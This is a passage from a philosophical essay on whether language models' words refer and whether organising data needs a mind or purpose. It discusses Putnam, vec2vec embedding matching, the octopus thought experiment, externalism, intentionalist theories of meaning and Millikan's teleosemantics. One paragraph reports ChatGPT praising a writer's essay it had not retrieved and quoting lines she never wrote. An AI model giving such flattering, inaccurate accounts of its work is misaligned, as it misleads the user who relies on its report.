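An obvious reply is that S is a list that somebody drew up to fit, not a real relation between teacups. Putnam defined state A for his rock in the same way. The philosopher David Lewis later developed a reply of this kind, in which words refer, where possible, to the more natural groupings in the world. All cats together are a more natural group than a random mixture of cats and teacups. But on this view, what a symbol refers to depends partly on the nature of the things and relations, and not on structure alone.

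In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam argued that fixing the truth value of every sentence does not fix what the words refer to. Suppose we reinterpret our words by swapping a cat called Tibbles with a certain cherry, so that "Tibbles" refers to the cherry and "is asleep" applies to the cherry whenever the cat is asleep. "Tibbles is asleep" is then true exactly when it was true before. If we reinterpret every other word by the same swap, no sentence changes its truth value. So even if a model had learned every true sentence, those sentences would not determine whether "Tibbles" refers to the cat or the cherry.

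Most people would answer that the cat, not the cherry, led its owners to use the name. Putnam replied that this answer is one more sentence, and that we can reinterpret the word "led" too. Critics, including Lewis, objected that the causal connection itself fixes what the name refers to, however anyone describes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes an example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe that supports them. A photograph looks equally like Judy and her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because Judy was in front of the camera, whether or not anyone labels it.

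### Matching one structure with another

The table of four words is unusually regular. Slightly different counts would remove the ambiguity between animals and vehicles:

| | feed | drive |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 7 | 1 |
| dog | 5 | 3 |
| car | 2 | 6 |
| van | 1 | 7 |

Only one of the 48 ways of attaching the words fits this table. Real vocabularies have many thousands of words with very uneven statistics, so an embedding space may have few symmetries or none. If two models trained on different texts have similar, irregular spaces, a program might be able to match the spaces without any examples of matching points.

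Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built such a program, called vec2vec, for embeddings of short passages instead of single words. They gave it a million vectors from one embedding model and a million from another, with each set made from different passages. The program learned to translate vectors from one space into the other. During training, it was penalised if a second network could distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, or if a vector translated to the other space and back did not return to its starting point. It also had to keep passages as similar to one another after translation as they should be in the target space.

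To test vec2vec, Jha and colleagues translated the vectors of 8,192 new passages at a time and checked whether the vector nearest each translation in the target space belonged to the same passage. A random guess would be right about once in 8,192 tries. For 20 combinations of text models, vec2vec was right between 82 and 100 per cent of the time. When they removed the penalty concerning similarity between passages, the result for one combination fell from 91 per cent to zero, so vec2vec depended on the kind of relation that the table records.

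The method has limits. With 10,000 vectors from one of the models instead of a million, the program was right only 1 per cent of the time, although with 50,000 it was right 81 per cent of the time. Training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues used the best of several runs. On medical records, which are very unlike the training passages, the program was right between 1 and 60 per cent of the time for models of different designs. The method also assumes that both sets of vectors come from text in the same language. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), matches the vectors using linear transformations. This fits Wang's result that models which predict equally well can differ by such a transformation.

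The results support the claim that large embedding spaces have few symmetries. If a space had many, a wrong match could meet all the program's requirements as well as the correct one, and the program would often have produced a wrong match.

A match between two spaces does not make their words refer to things. Suppose that in a French text, *chat*, *chien*, *voiture* and *camionnette* had exactly the counts in the irregular table. Somebody who knew neither language could pair *dog* with *chien*, because both have counts of 5 and 3. They could compile a correct bilingual word list this way without learning that either language mentions animals.

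Jha and colleagues recovered some of the original texts' content from the translated vectors. For some pairs of models, the reconstructed text revealed information about as many as 80 per cent of a sample of 50 company emails, as judged by a language model. This was possible because they could feed any text into the second model and see which vector came out, so they already had a link between its vectors and English. Matching the two models' vectors extended this existing link to the first model.

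Irregularity doesn't answer Newman's objection either. Vec2vec compares one relation, similarity, in both spaces. Newman lets us choose any relation, so we can give six teacups an irregular structure as easily as a regular one. To match embeddings with things, we would first have to settle which relation between things corresponds to distance in the embedding space.

### The dictionary and the octopus

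The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a similar worry about computer symbols in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more symbols, and the learner never reaches anything the symbols stand for. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He proposed connecting a basic stock of symbols to the senses. A system that can pick out horses and stripes by sight could then be told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise the first zebra it sees. The hint about *cat* helped in the same way, because one link to the outside settled most of the other rows.

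Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020. In their story, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. It does well at small talk. One day the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, and it has no useful answer.

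The story includes a prediction about behaviour and a claim about reference. The prediction has not held up for language models, since chatbots now give sensible advice about bears, although they have learned from far more text than two islanders could write. The claim about reference is unaffected, because a model could produce good advice from patterns in what people have written about bears. Researchers have disagreed about such models for years. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

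### Whether meaning needs reference

One response to the octopus thought experiment is that a lack of reference doesn't matter so much. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, the relations between a concept and other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives *justice*, *prime number* and *quark* as examples of concepts that perception doesn't ground directly. On this view, finding out whether a model has meanings requires examining how its internal states relate to one another, because its architecture, training data and objective don't show this.

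In the regular table, *cat* and *car* have exactly matching roles, so conceptual role can't distinguish them. In a large, irregular vocabulary, every word can have a unique role. But even a unique role may not fix what a word refers to, as Putnam argued with his example of Twin Earth. On this imaginary planet, the clear liquid in rivers and taps is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before modern chemistry, people there would have said the same things about "water" as people here, yet their word referred to XYZ and ours to H₂O. Language models trained on the two planets' writings could have identical parameters.

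Conceptual role can let a model infer "this is a tree" from "this is an elm", but it doesn't connect the model to actual elms. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this because they separate meaning from reference. Most philosophers think meaning requires reference, so part of the disagreement is about the word "meaning".

Leif Weatherby, a literary scholar, questions whether reference deserves its central place in theories of language. His book *Language Machines* (2025) returns to the structuralism of the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. As he explained in an interview with Robin Manley, structuralists saw language as the totality of signs in their relations to one another. On this view, the system comes first, and reference is one of the local functions that arise from it. Weatherby therefore rejects the "ladder of reference", his term for the idea that language has meaning because it ultimately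 rests on contact with things. Farrell (2025), reviewing the book in *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*, takes Weatherby's point to be that a model produces recognisable language even though its tokens relate only to other tokens. Farrell stresses that Weatherby doesn't deny that reality exists.

The success of language models is good evidence that a system can produce fluent text without consulting the things the text is about. It is weaker evidence that reference is secondary in language as a whole, because people who were talking about things wrote the training text. A language that nobody used to refer to anything might not have the same patterns.

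One of Weatherby's own examples illustrates the difficulty. A model summarized *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, a famous work of critical theory, well but made mistakes about a book by his colleague Matthew Handelman. It kept presenting mathematics as "socially constructed", which isn't Handelman's view. Weatherby suggests that many texts on nearby topics contain this phrase, whereas few discuss Handelman's subject. This explains where the phrase came from using only facts about texts. But Weatherby had to compare the model's output with what Handelman thinks to know that the model was wrong about the book.

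### Reference through other people's words

A word may refer to something even when its user knows almost nothing about it. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) begins with an example in which ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand while Luke, a logic student, sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem.

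Mandelkern and Linzen argue that correct beliefs and experience can't be what makes a word refer. Luke, in their example, has only just read about Peano, in an article consisting of one false sentence. His only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, yet when he says "Peano" he still refers to Peano. He does so because the name's history leads back through other speakers to people who used it for Peano. Experts can also help determine what a word refers to. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but someone who points at an elm and says "beech" is still wrong, because ordinary speakers rely on what experts mean by the word.

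This is a form of externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on things outside the person who has it. It offers an answer to the swapped table. Nothing in the numbers shows whether the words are about animals or vehicles, but people wrote *cat* in those sentences because of cats. Like Luke, a model doesn't need access to this history. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that form alone can't determine reference, but they point out that a model never receives form alone, because its training text has a history. On this view, structure by itself would still refer to nothing, and a model's words would get their reference from the people who wrote its training text.

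Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community, and they leave open whether it does. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* warns against making membership too easy, since Putnam himself required speakers to intend to refer to the same stuff as others do. Whether a model has such intentions is partly a question about its purposes.

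Their last example is Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to converse through a text-only screen. Most people would presumably accept that his words refer, although he is as isolated as a language model. This shows that isolation doesn't rule out reference, but not that a model is in Izzy's position. Izzy has a human mind, and when he writes "Get me out of here!" we assume he wants to get out.

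They also distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers. A photocopy of Luke's message contains a name that refers to Peano, but nobody thinks the photocopier refers to him. Unlike a photocopier, a language model composes new sentences, but their words may still have only derived intentionality, the aboutness a thing gets from its users or makers.

A causal theory also has to explain which cause in a chain a state is about. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dog causes an image on someone's retina, which causes a state in the brain, and the theory has to explain why that state is about the dog and not the image. In a language model, the chain runs from dogs to people to texts to tokens, so one can ask why a state of the model should be about dogs and not the word "dog". The encyclopedia reports no generally accepted way to pick out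 the right cause, even for people.

### Looking outside the machine

Externalism also affects where to look for an AI system's content. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe Lucie, who applies for a mortgage and gets a score of 550 from a neural network called SmartCredit. The bank offers to show her all the calculations, but nothing in them explains why the number is about her creditworthiness. With different training data, the same program might have rated people's political affiliation. Cappelen and Dever compare looking for content inside the network to examining a banknote's molecules to find out why it is valuable, when its value depends on how people use it.

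Cappelen and Dever think that philosophers have fitted existing externalist theories too closely to human beings. For example, a theory might say that a person's visual experience is about a snake because recognising snakes helped their ancestors survive. SmartCredit has no ancestors, so Cappelen and Dever want a more general theory in which something else, such as training history, can determine what a state is about. Mandelkern and Linzen are more optimistic that the standard theories already apply.

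Cappelen and Dever's advice is thus nearly the opposite of Piantadosi and Hill's, which is to look at the relations between internal states. The Othello experiments suggest that both kinds of evidence matter. Intervening on internal states showed which features of the board the network used, but these states were connected with Othello only because the training sequences came from the game. Comparing content with money also raises a problem for anyone who hopes to find original intentionality in a machine. A banknote becomes worthless if everybody stops accepting it. If the 550 is like the banknote, it is about Lucie's creditworthiness only as long as a practice of lending exists.

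Coelho Mollo and the philosopher Raphaël Millière want a connection that doesn't depend on interpreters in this way. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), they argue that replacing symbols with vectors doesn't solve Harnad's problem. They distinguish five kinds of grounding and treat referential grounding, a connection to the things themselves, as the central one. They think some models trained on text can achieve it, but they don't claim that the models understand anything. Referential grounding requires internal states to have both a causal history and functions that involve the world, as the smoke alarm's function is to indicate smoke.

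Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on human ratings may supply such functions. Suppose raters reward a model for naming Canberra as the capital of Australia and penalise it for naming Sydney. Training then favours internal states that lead to the correct answer, partly because Canberra is in fact the capital. But this raises a version of the smoke alarm's problem, because raters reward what they believe or like, and the states may have acquired the function of tracking the raters' opinions instead. The two functions lead to different answers only where the raters are wrong, so researchers would need to examine those cases to tell them apart.

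*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether a model could be just as successful without referential grounding. If it could, its success is no evidence of grounding. It is hard to see what would rule out that possibility for a model trained and tested only on text.

### "A world" or "the world"

Fazi grants a model "a world" of rich relations among words, but these relations don't connect the words to the world that people live in. For example, the model can connect the English word "sea" with the Italian "mare", but it doesn't connect either word to childhood summers by the Mediterranean.

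Denson attacks this distinction with an argument that Donald Davidson published in 1974. Davidson argued against the idea that people with very different concepts live, in effect, in different worlds. He associated a set of concepts with a language, or with several languages that people can translate into one another. A truly separate world would then mean a complete failure of translation. But if we could translate none of what somebody produced, we would have no reason to call it language. If we can translate most of it, we can find particular disagreements only because we agree about so much else.

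Denson applies this to hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that chatbots produce. When a chatbot describes a book that doesn't exist, readers call this an error because they take its other sentences to be about the same world of authors and libraries that they talk about themselves. He thinks the output largely refers to this world because of the people who wrote the training text. Training breaks the link between particular beliefs and particular sentences, but the writers' beliefs as a whole still shape the output. He also doubts that the Mediterranean example shows a difference between models and people. A model trained on enough writing from the coast might associate "mare" with childhood memories as well as most speakers of English or Italian do.

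Fazi replies that both the plausibility of a hallucination and the judgement that it is false come from people. She compares hallucinations to glitches, which disturb the user far more than they affect the machine. The model continues a text with probable words in the same way whether the result is true or false. In her view, humans and machines share tokens but not an ontology (a common stock of things that the tokens stand for).

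Fazi also rejects Davidson's account of his opponents. Thomas Kuhn, one of the philosophers of science he criticised, later said that translation fails only for certain groups of related terms, which still allows communication. Fazi therefore believes that separate worlds can interact, and she counts three: a machine world, a human world and a shared world. She says that if aliens landed on Earth, they would still approach us from their own world while both sides tried to build a common space.

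Denson's argument establishes less than he wants. A reader who takes the ants' sentence as English can say it is false because Peano didn't prove the theorem, even though the ants didn't refer to Peano. So readers can find an error by comparing the text with the world they share, even if the source of the text has no part in that world. Davidson's method is also meant for speakers, whose beliefs and meanings we work out together, but Denson sets the model's beliefs aside. His remark about the training text is more useful to him, because that text supplies the kind of history that distinguishes Luke from the ants.

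Fazi is right that the model's calculation is the same for true and false sentences, but this doesn't show that truth, for the model, is coherence. The regular table would be just as coherent with the animals and vehicles exchanged, and a consistent novel is coherent without being true. Newman's argument also casts doubt on the idea of a separate world, because an order made up only of internal relations fits any collection of the right size and so has no particular things in it. Fazi could accept this and say, as a structuralist, that the things in the model's world are only positions in its structure. But then "a world" means a pattern, and Denson needn't deny that the model has one.

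The vec2vec results are also weak evidence against the idea that each model has a world of its own. If different models organised text in unrelated ways, no program could match their embedding spaces. The match doesn't prove that the shared structure comes from the world, because all the models learned from human writing. Jha and colleagues also tested embedding models, not chatbots.

The dispute is easier to settle if we separate a model's sentences from the internal states that produce them. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument gives Denson a good case that the sentences are about our world, because the words in them come from people who used them to talk about it. Fazi's description fits the internal states better, at least for a model trained only on text, because those states produce the sentences through their relations to one another, whatever the words refer to.

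### Systems that see, search and act

Many current systems take images as well as text, search the web and run commands. This removes one limit that Denson describes. He imagines a philosopher friend saying "the cat is on the mat", which he takes for a textbook example until she points to an actual cat at the door. He writes that a language model has no access to such data. A system with a camera does, and it can give a different answer when the mat is empty.

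A camera also provides the kind of link that made the photograph a picture of Judy, because the system's state depends on the cat in front of it without anyone describing the cat in words. But the image arrives as numbers, so within the network it is more structure. An extra column in the regular table could count how often each word accompanies a picture with whiskers in it, which would break the symmetry between *cat* and *car*. These counts would still look like the other numbers, and would connect the table to cats only because cats had been in front of the cameras.

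Jha and colleagues also tried vec2vec on CLIP, an embedding model trained partly on pictures. Translations from text models into CLIP's space found the right passage at most 35 per cent of the time, and translations in the other direction at most 72 per cent. Training on pictures may change the structure a model builds, but CLIP also differs from the other models in other ways, and the test used only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for grounding, because grounding depends on whether internal states have acquired the function of tracking things.

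Web search adds less, because a system that looks up today's train times receives more text, whose words refer in the same way as those in its training data. But its answer now changes when the timetable does, whereas Luke would go on repeating his sentence about Peano until somebody corrected him.

Acting matters more to the dispute about errors. Suppose a system tries to open a file called "budget" and no such file exists. The computer returns an error message, and the system searches for the correct name. The wrong name has changed what the system does next, whether or not a person notices. This is hard to reconcile with Fazi's view that such errors exist only for people.

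If she replied that the error message is just more tokens, a similar objection would apply to human beings, whose brains receive only nerve signals. Her remark that people assign these systems their ends offers a better reply. The missing file is a failure only relative to the task of opening it, and if that task belongs entirely to the user, the error may too.

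## Whether organising needs a purpose or a mind behind it

People's purposes affect what counts as an error and also seem to affect how a machine organises data, because somebody decides what it should measure and compare. A small grouping problem shows how much can depend on that decision.

### Four reports and a choice of scale

Suppose a program has to divide four reports into two groups, given the number of pictures in each report and its age in years. With pictures as the first coordinate and age as the second, the reports lie at (0,0), (0,3), (4,0) and (4,3).

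K-means clustering, a standard method, squares each item's distance from the centre of its group, adds up the squares, and picks the groups with the smallest total. If the program pairs reports with the same number of pictures, every report lies 1.5 from its group's centre, and the total is 4 × 1.5² = 9. If it pairs reports of the same age, every report lies 2 from its group's centre, and the total is 4 × 2² = 16. The other five ways of making two groups have even higher totals, so the program groups the reports by number of pictures.

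If someone enters the ages in half-years, the old reports go from 3 to 6, although the reports are the same, and the program groups by age instead. A common remedy is to divide each column by its standard deviation, a measure of spread, so that the units no longer matter, but here that produces a tie.

| How the program measures age | Total if paired by pictures | Total if paired by age |
|---|---|---|
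| in years | 9 | 16 |
| in half-years | 36 | 16 |
| both columns in standard deviations | 4 | 4 |

The data don't support one grouping over the other until something, not necessarily a person, sets how many years count as much as one picture. A river sorts pebbles by density as well as size, so a small piece of iron ore may come to rest beside a larger piece of granite. Gravity and the drag of the water determine how much density counts relative to size.

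Training can also set the scale. Suppose the program has an adjustable weight for each column and learns to predict which reports readers will open. If readers open new reports and ignore old ones, whether or not the reports have pictures, training increases the weight on age because this reduces the prediction error. Nobody picks the weight, although a programmer picked what to predict. In evolution, nobody picks even a target. If red berries are poisonous and green ones are not, birds that distinguish berries mainly by size will eat more poison and leave fewer offspring. After many generations, the surviving birds will group berries by colour.

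People who build language models make more basic choices than which units to use. The University of Virginia School of Data Science's *What Large Language Models Know* describes how designers turned the distributional hypothesis into something a machine can measure, and calls this kind of step technical but ultimately interpretive. Somebody had to judge that the words around a word were worth counting. So a language model's organising depends on human purposes in that it would never have started without them.

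Those purposes don't have to be present while the program runs, because its settings are enough to produce the order. If one engineer ran the report program to help a librarian and another ran it on the same data only to see whether the processor overheats, both would get the same groups. A purpose does provide a standard for judging the order. The librarian may find that grouping by age is useless for somebody who wants illustrated reports, whereas the second engineer has no reason to prefer one grouping over another. A purpose also often explains why the settings are what they are.

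In *Why Computers Can't Act*, Baker defines agents as beings that can form intentions. Following the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, she treats intending as a disposition to think, with endorsement, thoughts such as "I shall do A", and she concludes that machines are not agents. On this definition, a training program doesn't intend to lower the loss, although engineers often say that it tries to. If Baker is right, the machine's grouping of the reports is not an action, unlike the librarian's shelving, but the machine still groups them, much as a river sorts pebbles.

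### The poem on the beach

The best-known argument that a text needs an intention behind it comes from literary theory. In *Protiv teorije*, the Croatian translation of their 1982 essay "Against Theory", Knapp and Michaels ask the reader to imagine walking on a beach and finding marks in the sand that spell out the first stanza of a poem by William Wordsworth. The walker can read the stanza without knowing or caring who wrote it, so it seems to have meaning without intention. Then a wave washes up and recedes, leaving the second stanza beneath the first.

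The walker now needs to explain the marks. If the sea is alive, or Wordsworth's ghost haunts it, the poem has an author. But if erosion produced the marks by accident, Knapp and Michaels think they are no longer words and merely resemble them. The walker had assumed an author without noticing. If people in lab coats then climbed out of a submarine, cheering that their experiment had worked, the marks would become words again, because there would be new evidence of an author. Knapp and Michaels conclude that a text's meaning is the same thing as its author's intention.

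Critics of language models often use Knapp and Michaels's beach story to argue that machine text only resembles language. But Knapp and Michaels themselves say that whether computers can speak depends on whether they can have intentions, and that the story doesn't help answer this.

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" and objected that the models' text has no communicative intent behind it, meaning that no speaker is trying to convey something to a hearer. *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* distinguishes this objection from Knapp and Michaels's similar argument. Bender and colleagues treat meaning and intent as separable, so they can ask for one to ground the other, whereas Knapp and Michaels deny that anyone can separate them.

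The beach story is a poor test of either claim because the wave lacks both an intention and a mechanism that connects it with English. Without that mechanism, the next wave will almost certainly leave nothing readable. A language model has such a mechanism. Testing what intention contributes requires cases with an orderly mechanism and no intention.

*Against Confusion* (Hobbs, 1988) uses a pocket calculator to argue that symbols can be interpreted without an intention behind them. Hobbs, an AI researcher, has the intuition that word-like marks left on a beach by chance would be words, since they would not otherwise be remarkable, but he thinks nobody's intuition about such an implausible event is worth much. He instead types 1129.35 − 959.47 into a calculator and gets 169.88. Neither he nor the manufacturer thought of that number beforehand, and he considers it trivial to credit a calculator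 with intentions. Yet he can read the number by the same rules as if a person had written it, enter it on his tax return and become legally responsible for it.

Hobbs agrees with Knapp and Michaels about a program that strings English words together at random. If it printed that Ronald Reagan was a communist, no one would come to believe it. Neither the random program nor the calculator has intentions, so intention can't explain why we rely on one and not the other. The obvious difference is that the calculator's output depends systematically on the numbers the user types in. *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* describes a more elaborate program, which gives a doctor a morning update on a baby in intensive care, based on the patient's history and instrument readings. It argues that such programs can, to some extent, perform speech acts. Here too, orderly processing partly explains what Knapp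 and Michaels attribute to intention.

They could answer that the calculator's designers intended every correct result in advance, just as a lawmaker can intend a law to cover cases she never thinks of. Hobbs believes the designers are too far removed from the resulting number for this to be true. The answer is at least reasonable for a calculator, whose designers knew the rules of subtraction and built them in. It is harder to defend for a language model, because nobody wrote rules that determine what it writes.

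Literary critics are still arguing about the essay. In *What if?*, a reply to an article that Michaels published in December 2025, Bewes holds that an author's intentions contribute to a work's meaning but don't determine it. He also reports the critic Nicholas Brown's suggestion that an intention need not be an event in the artist's mind, and that a purposiveness within the work itself would count. If Brown is right, the argument no longer clearly excludes machines, because a text's order might serve a purpose without anyone having planned it.

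### Which bat is in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make the argument more carefully in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models don't have them.

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so her listeners naturally take her to mean that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about, even though a more sensible interpretation was available.

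This example shows only that an intention can select one of two meanings that English already gives to "bat". Without an intention behind it, the sentence might be ambiguous, but an ambiguous sentence isn't meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore argue more generally that a string of letters could belong to any number of possible languages, and that only conventions give it a meaning in one of them. Speakers have to connect their words with a particular set of conventions. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. Speakers need not do this consciously. An implicit intention is enough, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe as a connection from internal representations to behaviour.

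They give several reasons for thinking that models lack even implicit intentions. Models learn only to predict tokens, so if they intend anything, it is to predict the next token. They also choose tokens partly at random, so they may answer the same question inconsistently. Finally, a model gives the letters "bat" the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket.

That last point is true only of the vector that enters the network. After the attention layers, the vector at "bat" in "the cave was dark and a bat" will usually differ from the one in "he picked up his pads and a bat". If that difference leads the model to mention wings after the first phrase and a ball after the second, it begins to look like a connection from an internal state to behaviour. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's stronger reply is that the vectors are open to many interpretations. They point out that the same type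 of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, and that nothing in it indicates which kind of data it has. But nerve cells carry similar signals for sounds and sights, so they also need to explain why human internal states are about anything.

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about the outputs without crediting machines with minds. They call meaning "a low bar" that chatbots clear because of the social conventions and mechanical processes that also underlie human language. They note that people's words can also depart from what they have in mind. One of their reasons for thinking that the outputs have meaning is that we can call them false or misleading only if we give them their ordinary meaning, much as Denson argued about hallucinations. For example, in 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT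 to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It produced a sentence calling one essay "a stunning piece", although the system had not retrieved the text, and later quoted lines she hadn't written.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept most of this description, since they agree that outputs seem meaningful and can help people form true beliefs. The disagreement is about whether readers find meaning in the text or supply it. *AI-generated podcasts* (2025) notes that critics also study a text's wording, history and reception, which remain even if no author intended anything.

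Whichever side is right about the outputs, little follows about whether organising needs a purpose or a mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe in some detail how a language model relates each token to the others and picks up statistical patterns across long passages. They use this description as evidence that the model is not trying to tell anyone about bats, so their argument assumes that the organising takes place. Waves can also sort the pebbles on a beach by size. If the wave that accidentally left Wordsworth's lines in the sand had also sorted the shingle nearby, nobody would need a mind to explain the sorting.

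People wrote most of a typical model's training text and meant something by it, so the model's input contains words even by an intentionalist's standard. An intentionalist could still deny that the model's outputs are words, but that wouldn't show that the model can't be organising words. What the model does with the words in its input is a separate question about its internal states. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) separates the two questions by distinguishing a theory of how sentences get their meaning from a theory of how mental states do.

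### Brentano's thesis and borrowed aboutness

The philosopher Franz Brentano made aboutness central to the modern theory of mind in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). He observed that anyone who desires desires something, and anyone who judges affirms or denies something. He claimed that all mental phenomena have an object in this way and that no physical phenomenon does.

People who think aboutness can't be an ordinary physical relation usually argue that its object may not exist. A child can wait for Father Christmas but can't stand next to him. Being next to something, causing it or being heavier than it requires both things to exist, whereas thinking of something seems to require only the thinker.

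If Brentano is right, a machine has states that are about something only if it has mental phenomena. His thesis still allows a machine without them to put things in order, because an order can consist entirely of ordinary relations between existing things, such as the distance between two vectors in a computer. The thesis would rule out mindless organising only if organising were itself a mental act, and Brentano's argument about objects that don't exist gives no reason to think it is.

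John Searle made a distinction that allows machines a lesser kind of aboutness. He compared three sentences. "I am thirsty" describes a state that is directed at drinking, whatever anyone else thinks about it. Searle called this original, or intrinsic, intentionality. The statement that a certain French sentence means "I am very thirsty" describes a meaning the sentence has only because French speakers use it that way. This is derived intentionality. "My lawn is thirsty" is figurative, because the lawn behaves somewhat as if it wanted water but doesn't want anything. Searle called this "as-if" intentionality and insisted that it wasn't intentionality at all. Otherwise, he thought, everything would have a mind, since even water running downhill behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom.

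For Searle, the words on a chatbot's screen have derived intentionality, and talk of what the chatbot wants or believes describes as-if intentionality. He can accept that something happens inside the machine, just as he can accept that a lawn absorbs water. His separate argument about syntax would lead him to object to calling the process computation unless an observer is involved.

Derived aboutness can also change while the order stays the same. If everyone forgot English overnight, the program that groups *cat* with *dog* would still calculate the same distances.

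Daniel Dennett rejected the contrast between original and derived intentionality. He imagined someone who wants to survive for centuries frozen and builds a robot to protect the freezer. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and perhaps bargain with other robots, without instructions from its owner. Searle would say that the robot's goals derive from the owner's. Dennett replied that our own goals are then derived too, because natural selection shaped us as machines for preserving genes. Critics can answer that natural selection, unlike the owner, has no goals from which ours could derive. But if a mindless process can produce creatures with real intentionality, then intentionality doesn't always require a mind behind the process that produces it.

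### Aboutness from selection

Ruth Millikan tried to explain how selection could produce aboutness in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Her theory starts with functions. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, since hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. A function in this sense is an effect that helps explain why things of that kind were copied or kept, so a thing can have a purpose without anyone having had that purpose in mind.

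On Millikan's account, signals get their content from the functions of the creatures that use them. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. They still respond this way because diving helped their ancestors survive when there was real danger, so the slap means danger. It would mean this even if most slaps were false alarms, as long as the true ones did enough good to keep the practice going. A slap can also warn of a wolf that isn't there, so Millikan can explain how a signal can be about something absent, which is one of the features that seemed to separate aboutness from physical relations.

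Whether a language model has aboutness of this sort depends on whether training counts as selection. In natural selection, many variants exist, some leave more copies than others, and the copies inherit the traits that made the difference. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a language model, involves no competing population of networks and no reproduction. It calculates each change to a single set of weights without first trying out alternatives.

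The difference may matter less than it seems. Suppose a program instead trained the four-word model by making many copies, giving each a tiny random change and keeping only those with a lower loss. On average, the changes it kept would point in the direction gradient descent takes. In both procedures, the number for *cat* ends up on the same side as *feed* because putting it there improved the predictions, so past effects explain its position, as with the heart. Millikan and Dretske also held that learning within an animal's lifetime can create functions, and learning doesn't require reproduction.

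A strict reading of "selection" would exclude gradient descent, while a reading that covers learning would probably include it. The broader reading seems more reasonable. Otherwise, two networks with the same weights and nearly the same training could differ in whether their internal states are about anything, merely because one training procedure calculated a change to the weights and the other tried it out. But the broader reading may support a weaker conclusion about the model than its defenders want. If training rewards only token prediction, then predicting tokens is the most obvious function of the model's internal states, and it remains unclear whether those states are about cats or about the word "cat".

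Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by pure chance, produces an exact physical copy of him that walks and talks as he did. On Millikan's theory, the copy would have no thoughts at first, because its parts have no history and so no functions. Many philosophers consider this a serious objection to the theory, though Millikan accepted the result.

The same could happen with a language model. Suppose a computer fills a network with random numbers and, by a very unlikely coincidence, they match a trained model's weights exactly. On Millikan's theory, the trained model's states may be about something, but the accidental copy's states aren't about anything. Yet both networks turn a new text into the same vectors, with the same distances between them. So if aboutness comes from past selection, a system can organise new text without it.

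Selected functions do help explain the order. The accidental copy groups *cat* with *dog* by luck, whereas the trained model does so because similar groupings reduced its errors. Even in the trained model, the organising comes first, as it did with Othello-GPT's record of the board, and the network's states acquire functions, if they ever do, as training organises them.

### Aboutness from experience

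Defenders of phenomenal intentionality think that original aboutness comes from phenomenal consciousness, or experience, and that selection and other outside connections can't provide it. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued for a version of this view in 2002, and Angela Mendelovici developed another in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018).

Horgan and Tienson ask us to imagine two people whose experiences have always been exactly alike, although one is a brain in a vat that gets all its signals from a computer. When the ordinary person sees an apple on a table, the brain seems to see one too, but it is mistaken. To be mistaken in this way, the brain must have an experience that presents an apple, even if neither it nor its ancestors ever dealt with one. Horgan and Tienson conclude that any aboutness the two people share must come from their shared experience.

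Externalists can reject the description of the case. Putnam argued that such a brain could not think about real trees or vats, since it has never had any connection with them. Horgan and Tienson partly agree. They accept that a thought about a particular person, or about water rather than a similar liquid, depends partly on links with the outside world, but they maintain that those links build on a more basic layer of content supplied by experience.

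Mendelovici uses colour to argue against tracking theories, which hold that an experience is about whatever in the world it reliably responds to. The blue of a clear sky seems to be a simple quality spread over it, but the visual system responds to a complicated mixture of wavelengths. Tracking theories therefore seem to give the experience the wrong content, because nothing in it presents wavelengths. Their defenders can answer that an experience may represent wavelengths without revealing what they are, just as people talked about water long before they knew any chemistry.

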